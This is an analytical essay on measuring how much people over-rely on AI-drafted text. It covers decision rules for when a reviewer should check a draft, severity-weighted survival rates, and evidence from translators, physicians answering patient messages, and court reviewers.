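The survival rate counts every surviving error against the reviewer. A physician who compared every word of a note with the recording would have a very low rate but might spend longer than if they had written the note themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming a code change as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, which can be rational even for a careful person when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It describes experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less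 effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

The decision whether to check a passage can be written as a rule. Before the reviewer looks at the passage, there is a chance *q* that it contains an error and a chance *d* that a check would find it. Checking costs *C*, a repair costs *R*, and an error left in place costs *L* on average, allowing for the chance that somebody else catches it.

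1. Skipping the check costs *q* × *L* on average.
2. Checking costs *C*, plus *q* × *d* × *R* for the repairs, plus *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L* for the errors the check misses.
3. Checking is therefore cheaper when *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *C* + *q* × *d* × *R*.

In words, a reviewer should check for an error when the expected loss prevented is greater than the time needed to find and fix it. The table uses the earlier estimates of loss, measured in staff time: ten seconds for a misspelling, a ten-minute phone call for a missing referral date and an average of two hours for a tenfold overdose. The other figures are invented, including the assumption that reviewers find 90% of the errors they check for.

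| Possible error | Chance it is there | Time to check | Time to repair | Loss if left | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost of finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dose | 2% | 30 s | 10 s | 7,200 s | 130 s | 30 s |
| Missing referral date | 5% | 30 s | 10 s | 600 s | 27 s | 30 s |
| Misspelling | 30% | 20 s | 3 s | 10 s | 3 s | 21 s |

On these figures, checking the dose is clearly worthwhile and proofreading for spelling is not. The referral date is borderline, and a careful physician could choose to check it or not. The plain survival rate counts all three misses as overreliance, while the weighted rate counts them as overreliance to different degrees. Under the cost rule, only leaving the dose unchecked is clearly overreliance.

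Once the reviewer has noticed an error, the effort of finding it no longer matters, and the rule becomes "repair if *L* is greater than *R*". A reviewer who sees the misspelling that wasn't worth hunting for should fix it, because the fix takes three seconds and saves later readers ten. Leaving an error that somebody has already pointed out is therefore much harder to defend. Transcriptionists put question marks in the text where they cannot make out a word. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

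The same arithmetic applies to a whole review. The average recording was 507 words long. The study did not measure reading time, but if that many words take two and a half minutes to read, the physicians needed about nine hours for the 217 notes. They removed at least 20 significant errors, which is at most 27 minutes of reading per significant error. The review was worth the time if a significant error does more harm than the loss of 27 minutes of a physician's time, even if minor errors do no harm.

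### How much checking is enough

Reviewers also decide how long to keep checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on the time AI saves, models this decision with the mathematics of search. It assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters. If there is one, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time needed to find it. Each extra minute of checking therefore adds less to that chance than the one before.

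One more minute of checking finds an error with a probability equal to the share of drafts with an undiscovered error divided by *k*, and each error found saves *L* − *R* minutes. The reviewer should therefore stop when that share has fallen to *k* ÷ (*L* − *R*), where another minute of checking saves only a minute on average. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find (*k*), 10 to repair (*R*) and 600 to sort out later (*L*), so the stopping point is 5 ÷ 590 = 0.85% of drafts. The table extends this example to errors that take less or more time to sort out later, assuming that one draft in ten starts out with an error.

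| Loss if the error stays | Best checking time | Drafts signed with the error | Reasonable survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | 10% | 100% |
| 10 hours | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| 100 hours | 24 minutes | 0.08% | 0.8% |

A sensible reviewer always lets some errors survive, but the share falls steeply as the errors get worse. This suggests measuring overreliance at each severity level as the amount by which a reviewer's survival rate exceeds the sensible reviewer's. A survival rate of 8.5% is ordinary good practice for ten-hour errors but about ten times too high for hundred-hour errors.

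Suppose a reviewer believes that one draft in a hundred has a ten-hour error, when the true rate is one in ten. Given that belief, the best checking time is about 50 seconds, which misses 85% of the errors. Compared with the best checking time for the true rate, this saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 33 minutes overall once the later damage is included. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes, so it is safer to trust the AI too little than too much.

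Whether a reviewer is to blame for missing an error depends on where their belief about the AI's error rate came from. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, which could check AI-written financial briefs by looking up any of nine figures. The prompt said that each lookup would take 3 minutes and that a wrong figure that got through would lose 10 hours. Reviewers who were told that 3% of briefs had an error, when the true share was 30%, looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of their briefs went out with a wrong figure. When reviewers were told the true share, none of their briefs did. At 3%, the expected loss is 18 minutes and a full check takes 27, so skipping the full check made sense given what they had been told. The experiment used a single AI model and gave it explicit time figures, and Lijo states that the results are not direct evidence about people. But human reviewers get similar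 information from sales material and training sessions, so an audit should record what they were told about the AI's error rate.

The exact figures depend on the search formula and on the assumption of one error per draft. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the simple relationship between error rate and checking time no longer held, but over-trust still never made the work slower or left fewer errors in it.

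### Judging the decision as well as the outcome

Decision theory compares a choice with the best choice available on the same information, regardless of the outcome. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) shows how far this comparison can differ from counting errors. In this computer simulation, each user can answer alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked or verify it. An AI answer accepted unchecked scores 0 if it is right, 0.5 if it is partly right and 1 if it is wrong. Biswas calls the result severity-weighted, although it grades how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does.

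Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and that the user's best option is to accept its answers unchecked. A user who always does so still scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15 for overreliance. Biswas therefore prefers *regret*, the value a user loses compared with making the best choice. This user's regret is zero.

The two measures also revealed different problems in the simulation. On hard tasks with a poor AI, overreliance was 0.28 and regret was 0.17. With a good AI, overreliance fell to 0.12 but regret rose to 0.44, because users deferred to the AI even when they would have done better alone. Users of the poor AI accepted more wrong answers but lost less by doing so, since their own answers would have been bad too.

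Mistakes can also come from checking too little or from checking the wrong things. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes for people who choose between their own answer and the AI's. It measures both in lost payoff, so a wrong choice loses little in a close call and a lot in a clear case.

Their method can be adapted to reviewing a note. Suppose a physician's best possible review would save 90 minutes of expected loss, after subtracting the time spent. The physician checks only six statements, which saves 30 minutes, while the best six would have saved 70. Of the 60 minutes lost, 20 come from checking too little and 40 from checking the wrong statements. The invented reviewer who fixed every misspelling and left the overdose mostly had the second problem, and a reminder to "check more" might only have led them to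 fix more minor errors.

A hospital can use this split only roughly. The original method requires an answer the person recorded before seeing the AI's, and a physician who uses a scribe usually hasn't written a note of their own to compare with the draft.

### Whose loss counts

The rule's result depends on whose loss it uses. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how hard to check by weighing their own gains and losses. In its main example, a failure is a loss of 12 units to the institution and 6 to the worker, and only 30% of the worker's effort counts as a loss to the institution. The worker can then rationally check less than the institution would like, without being lazy or misjudging the AI. A small difference in checking skill can also determine whether a worker checks AI output or accepts it unread.

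The people who lose most from court errors are outside the court. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded and the creditor had asked to win by default. Staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had decided for the creditor and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether.

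No AI had drafted these filings, but the reviewer faces the same problem. An attorney with four minutes may be using them as well as anyone could, while a defendant still loses wages over a debt that was too old to enforce. If the rule includes the defendant's loss, more checking is probably worth the time, and the court is providing too little time for it. For a signed clinic note, *L* should likewise include the harm to the patient. Auditors who find high survival rates among physicians with two minutes per note should look at the schedule before blaming the physicians.

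### Severe errors that are hard to see

Severity weights may penalize reviewers for missing errors that nobody could be expected to catch. In the same court study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without an AI assistant that recommended a verdict on each requirement. Without the assistant, they caught 86% of the 44 minor defects but only 73% of the 11 defects that should have ended the case. Three misses in 11 could easily be chance, but a heavy weight on such defects would make these students look careless even though they had no AI to rely on.

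The best reply is to compare reviewers with people who did the same work without AI. Worledge and colleagues counted over-reliance only where the AI's recommendation was wrong, an assisted student accepted it, and an unassisted student had judged the same requirement correctly. Each requirement had few such cases, and assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes. With the assistant, students caught 82% of the most serious defects, one more than without it. The comparison is imperfect because different students reviewed each case. The website also marked any requirement unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, so a student who ran out of time could appear to have accepted a wrong recommendation.

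Hospitals could plant the same errors in AI drafts and in notes presented as a colleague's. If reviewers miss a severe error equally often in both, reliance on the AI does not explain the misses.

The difficulty of spotting an error also only partly excuses missing it, because the reviewer can choose a more thorough check. Huang and colleagues assume that the first minutes of checking find obvious errors and that deeper checks, such as redoing a calculation or asking an expert, take more effort. Suppose a quick read can't catch a tenfold dose, but comparing the note with the recording takes two minutes and finds it 90% of the time. With the earlier figures, this check is still just worth doing, because it takes 120 seconds and prevents an expected loss of 130 seconds. A miss is excusable when the time needed for the check that would have caught the error exceeds the expected loss it prevents.

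### Severity that nobody knows in advance

Graders assign severity weights to errors they have already found. The reviewer had to decide where to look without knowing whether there was an error or how serious it was, so using the weights to score that decision relies on hindsight.

Reviewers do know which passages could hide a serious error. A wrong number in a medication list can injure someone, but a wrong word about the patient's trip to the clinic probably can't. The physicians in the dictation study may have used this knowledge. When they reviewed the notes, medication errors fell from 15 to 6, while errors in physical examination findings stayed at 15. These counts are small, and the counts after review include any errors introduced during it, but they fit the idea that physicians check medications most carefully.

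An auditor can weight a missed error in two ways. To judge the reviewer, the auditor should use the average severity of errors in that kind of passage, set before the audit. To judge the note, the auditor should use the severity of the actual error. Suppose two physicians each sign a draft without looking at the dose, and one draft halves the dose while the other doubles it. The physicians' decisions were equally bad, but their patients face different risks.

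A list of risky passages would not reliably cover errors that could be anywhere, such as a lost prefix or a reversed verb. In one dictation, the physician said "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia", meaning that cancer was still possible, and the software wrote "adequate". In another, the patient disagreed with a recommendation, and the software wrote that the patient "did agree". An omission leaves no passage to list, so the auditor would have to set its weight from the facts in the recording.

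### Weights and costs chosen after the result

A manager who picks the weights after seeing the results can excuse careless review. The cost rule makes this easier, because raising the estimated checking time or lowering the estimated loss can make almost any miss look like a reasonable decision.

The audit plan therefore has to fix the checking times, losses and error rates in advance, as well as the weights, and the auditor should not know whose note they are grading. Lijo froze the hypotheses and analysis code after a pilot on different filings and before the main experiment, but did not submit them to an outside registry. A hospital could give its plan to someone outside the department.

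Another safeguard is to report how long a serious error would have to take to fix for the verdict to change. If one reviewer spends 18 minutes less on each draft than a colleague and lets through three more serious errors per hundred drafts, the time saved per extra error is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. The shortcut is reasonable only if a serious error takes less than ten hours to fix. Lijo calls this figure the *break-even defect cost* and calculates it for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the model handled badly. One group finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI and was right 24.5 percentage points less often, so the break-even figure was about 47 minutes per wrong answer. A client can decide whether that is acceptable without agreeing on any weights.

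The claim that an AI's drafts are now good enough to sign unread also needs evidence. If checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts have a serious error, Lijo calculates that a team would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding one to be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below that threshold. For errors that each waste a hundred hours, the team would need about 3,600 drafts.

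## Which errors reviewers of AI drafts leave in place

Under the cost rule, a sensible reviewer would search for overdoses and leave misspellings in place. Research on translators and physicians gives some idea of whether real reviewers do this.

### Highlighting errors for professional translators

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct machine translations of English social media posts and biomedical abstracts, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. A quarter of the translators saw plain text. The others saw highlights on passages that might contain errors, and each of these groups had a different source of highlights:

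- An error detector trained on translations in which people had marked the mistakes.
- The translation model's own uncertainty about its wording.
- Earlier edits, meaning passages that at least two of three other translators had changed.

The researchers planted 13 errors that they called critical, such as a deleted "no" or two swapped numbers. Translators without highlights left 56% of these errors unedited, and the groups with highlights left 37% to 40%. The share of errors that survived may be slightly higher, because an edit can replace one mistake with another.

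The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators who saw these highlights still left 40% of the errors in place. The highlights based on earlier edits marked only about 65% of the errors, so at most one of the three earlier translators had changed the passage in the remaining cases. Most translators thought the highlights had neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors, and some called them "more of an eye distraction".

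The gain from highlights also depended heavily on one document, which contained three wrong acronyms that none of the translators without highlights changed. When those three errors are excluded, the groups with highlights edited 65% to 70% of the planted errors and the group without them edited 57%, which halves the gain for two of the three kinds of highlight.

### Errors the translation model made itself

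Sarti and colleagues also had other translators mark every error in the draft and edited versions of 148 randomly sampled segments. The table gives the average number of errors per translator. A major error counts for 5 points and a minor error for 1, the weights that Freitag and colleagues used.

| | Major | Minor | Total | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian draft | 55 | 95 | 150 | 370 |
| No highlights | 19 | 79 | 98 | 174 |
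| Highlights from earlier edits | 6 | 38 | 44 | 68 |
| Highlights from model uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 119 | 287 |
| Highlights from trained detector | 28 | 71 | 99 | 211 |
| Dutch draft | 39 | 95 | 134 | 290 |
| No highlights | 24 | 77 | 101 | 197 |
| Highlights from earlier edits | 32 | 88 | 120 | 248 |
| Highlights from model uncertainty | 18 | 66 | 84 | 156 |
| Highlights from trained detector | 30 | 104 | 134 | 254 |

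On this measure, highlights had no consistent benefit. Four of the six groups with highlights left more major errors than the translators without highlights in the same language. The graders' overall quality ratings (0 to 100) rose substantially after editing but differed little between groups. Sarti and colleagues conclude that highlights may bring a narrow improvement that broad quality ratings miss. The results on the planted errors fit that conclusion, but each row of the table covers only three people, so individual differences could explain much of the variation.

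Two Italian groups of translators left almost the same number of errors, 98 without highlights and 99 with the trained detector. The second group left nine more major errors, however, so it had 21% more points when errors were weighted by severity. It had also edited more, changing 16% of the characters compared with 5%.

Major errors fell by a larger share than minor ones in all eight groups. Overall, editing cut major errors by 47% and minor ones by 21%. This is the best evidence here that reviewers deal with severe errors first, but the counts include errors that translators introduced, and a partly fixed major error can be counted as a minor one. For example, in the Italian group without highlights, major readability errors fell from 17 to 5 while minor ones rose from 25 to 30.

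### When one reviewer leaves all the critical errors

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* compared two groups of reviewers editing French machine translations of research abstracts about natural language processing. One group consisted of 16 specialists in that field. The other, which the study calls "Translators", had four people, a mix of translators, linguists, students and professors. Graders recorded what happened to each error in the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, so survival rates can be calculated.

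| | Specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 353 | 358 |
| Repaired | 255 | 194 |
| Surviving unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| Altered but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Introduced | 33 | 26 |
| Survival rate, counting altered errors | 28% | 46% |
| Quality score | 87.2 | 77.9 |

The quality score is 100 minus the penalty points per 100 words of source text, with severity weights of 1, 5 and 25. The unedited drafts averaged 61.7, a loss of 38.3 points. The specialists' versions lost 12.8 points and the translators' lost 22.1, which are 33% and 58% of the drafts' loss. If every error counts equally, including those introduced during editing, the figures are 37% and 53%. Severity weights therefore widen the gap between the groups from 16 percentage points to 24.

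COMET, an automatic quality score, reflected almost none of this, rising by 0.8 points for the specialists and 0.7 for the translators across all the texts they edited.

Every critical error left after editing was in a single text edited by one translator. According to the study, the problem may lie with that person rather than with translators in general. One critical error in an abstract of average length, about 150 words, would lower that abstract's score by 16.6 points and the average for a group's 24 abstracts by 0.7. Two such errors would account for 1.4 points of the 9.3-point gap between the groups, and it would take about 13 to account for all of it. The translators would probably have come second even without the critical errors, since they also left more errors in total.

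In a closer comparison, one text could easily decide which group does better. Suppose two groups each edit 24 texts. Group X leaves eight minor errors in every text, for a total of 192 points. Group Y leaves seven in each, but one of its texts also has three critical errors, so its total is 168 + 75 = 243 points. If we remove that text from both groups, X has 184 points and Y has 161, so Y does better.

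Anyone comparing groups on a weighted score can recalculate the result without each reviewer in turn. If leaving out one person changes the ranking, the comparison mostly reflects that person's work. This is most likely in small groups, such as the four translators here.

The result also doesn't establish that specialists edit better than translators, because the researchers encouraged the specialists to edit translations of their own publications. An author already knows what the abstract should say and can spot a wrong term without consulting the English, while a translator has to work out the meaning.

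### Physicians answering patients' messages

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to handle 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four.

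Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes errors ranging from a spelling mistake to a missed emergency. The consequences in this table are worst plausible outcomes, assigned here for illustration.

| Error in the draft | Worst plausible consequence |
|---|---|
| Typo in a drug name | Confusion, or the wrong drug if the misspelling resembles another name |
| Outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice | A missed or badly timed dose |
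| Urgent signs of a possible blood clot not recognised | Death, if a clot reaches the lungs |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, treated as a stomach bug | Coma or death without prompt treatment |

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, whether it was a typo or an emergency, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. Severity does not seem to have guided their attention, since 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis, the error most likely to kill.

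In this case, weighting the errors by severity can't move the group's survival rate outside the range of 65% to 75%. The group's rate is a weighted average of the rates for the four errors, which all lie in that range.

Weights could still distinguish individual physicians, because one who caught only the two emergencies would have the same unweighted error survival rate as one who caught only the other two errors.

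For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without changing a word, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the amount of editing as a common measure in research on AI-drafted replies, but that measure would not show that the edited drafts still contained the error.

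The physicians in the simulation missed dangerous errors during review, but it's unclear how much of this was due to the AI, because all 20 worked from AI drafts and no comparison group answered the same messages unaided. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less watchful. This is plausible, and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

### Severity and visibility

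When the software made the errors, reviewers usually seem to catch severe ones more often than minor ones. The translators removed a larger share of major errors, and the physicians who signed dictated notes removed about half of the clinically significant errors but only about a quarter of the others. With planted errors, the pattern disappears or reverses. The physicians answering messages missed emergencies at least as often as a typo.

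Visibility could explain the difference. When a translation model makes a major error, the sentence often stops making sense, so anyone reading it will notice. A planted error usually reads smoothly, because the researcher changed one word in a good sentence. Severity and visibility may also be linked by definition. Sarti and colleagues' instructions to graders and Freitag and colleagues' definition both allow an error to count as major partly because of where it appears in the text. If conspicuous errors are more likely to be called major, major errors will look easier to catch.

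Planted errors that researchers give the same label can also differ greatly in how hard they are to find. The table covers some of the 13 errors planted in the highlighting experiment and gives the number of translators who edited each one, combining those who worked with and without highlights.

| Planted error | Edited by (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Title of a video game translated word for word | 23 |
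| Wrong number | 19 |
| Verb changed to its opposite | 18 |
| One enzyme replaced by another | 17 |
| Two numbers swapped | 10 |
| "No" deleted from "no significant differences" | 10 |
| Wrong acronym, in the document described above | 6 |

All but one translator fixed the error in the game title, which would probably have amused readers and misled nobody. More than half failed to restore the deleted "no", an omission that reversed a medical study's finding. The researchers called both errors critical. If an auditor gave the title error a weight of 1 and the deleted "no" a weight of 25, the weighted survival rate for these two errors would be 56%, compared with 31% on a plain count.

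An experiment could separate the effect of an error's severity from the effect of its visibility by varying the two independently. For example, researchers could plant the same tenfold error in the dose of a dangerous drug and in the dose of a harmless vitamin, and make each error either easy to spot, by writing an absurd number of tablets, or hard to spot, by changing a unit. If reviewers caught the dangerous errors more often at the same level of visibility, severity would be guiding their checks. If only visibility mattered, a hospital would do better to change how the draft displays doses than to remind physicians to concentrate.

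Fox and colleagues suspect that errors in AI scribe notes follow the same pattern. They expect a signing clinician to read past an invented calendar date because it looks like careful work. They advise clinicians to check a few things closely before signing, including allergies and medication, examinations that could not have been done by phone, and plans recorded as already carried out. In their audit, 44 of the 46 findings in the two largest groups of errors about plans recorded this way were critical. They stress that their view of what clinicians overlook is an inference that the audit did not test.

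That gap matters for regulation. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device, and Fox and colleagues point out that this classification rests on the clinician's review. Measuring which severe errors get through that review would directly test whether it can be relied on.

### Too few severe errors to compare reviewers

A study can report no severe errors because the grader did not count them. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025), an AI drafted summaries for two applications to begin testing drugs in people. A single experienced writer assessed the drafts before any human editing and found no "critical regulatory errors". The definition, set in advance, gave two examples: attributing a "no adverse effect" dose wrongly and leaving out a mandatory analysis of dose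 formulations. Yet the same paper reports that the AI assigned such doses to laboratory experiments where they did not belong and omitted the required dose-formulation analysis every time. By the paper's own definition, the count should probably not have been zero. The company that sells the drafting tool co-wrote the paper.

Even with good grading, one reviewer's catch rate for rare errors is hard to estimate precisely. A translator who edits 6 of 13 planted errors has a catch rate of 46%, but the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 71%, a range that fits both a careless reviewer and a fairly good one.

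The numbers are even smaller for errors that occur naturally. To distinguish a physician who leaves 30% of serious errors from one who leaves 60%, a hospital needs about 42 serious errors in each physician's drafts, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). At UC Davis, 19 of 356 drafts had an error rated 4 or 5. At that rate, the hospital would need about 790 drafts from each physician, or more than six months of notes, and someone would have to check all of them against the recordings.

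Planting errors in drafts avoids the wait for real ones but can make errors more common than they are in practice. In the patient-message simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty, about four times the share of UC Davis drafts with a serious error. If reviewers become less watchful when errors are rarer, as Biro and colleagues suggest, physicians may miss a larger share of errors at work than in an experiment.

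Severity weights make the comparison noisier, because most of the score comes from a few errors. Suppose a reviewer faces 200 cosmetic errors worth 1 point each and 10 harmful ones worth 25 each, and has an even chance of catching each one. The harmful errors are about 5% of the total but produce 97% of the random variation in the score. Two reviewers with the same habits would differ by more than 10 percentage points about four times in ten on the weighted survival rate, but only about once in 25 on the unweighted rate.

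Pooling physicians' notes helps because a department has far more serious errors than any one physician. If serious errors were as common in all 7,545 UC Davis drafts as in the 356 checked, about 400 drafts had one. Auditing a random quarter of the notes would find about 100 of these, enough to estimate the share of serious errors that survive the department's review to within about 10 percentage points. The same audit would find only about three for each of the 31 physicians.
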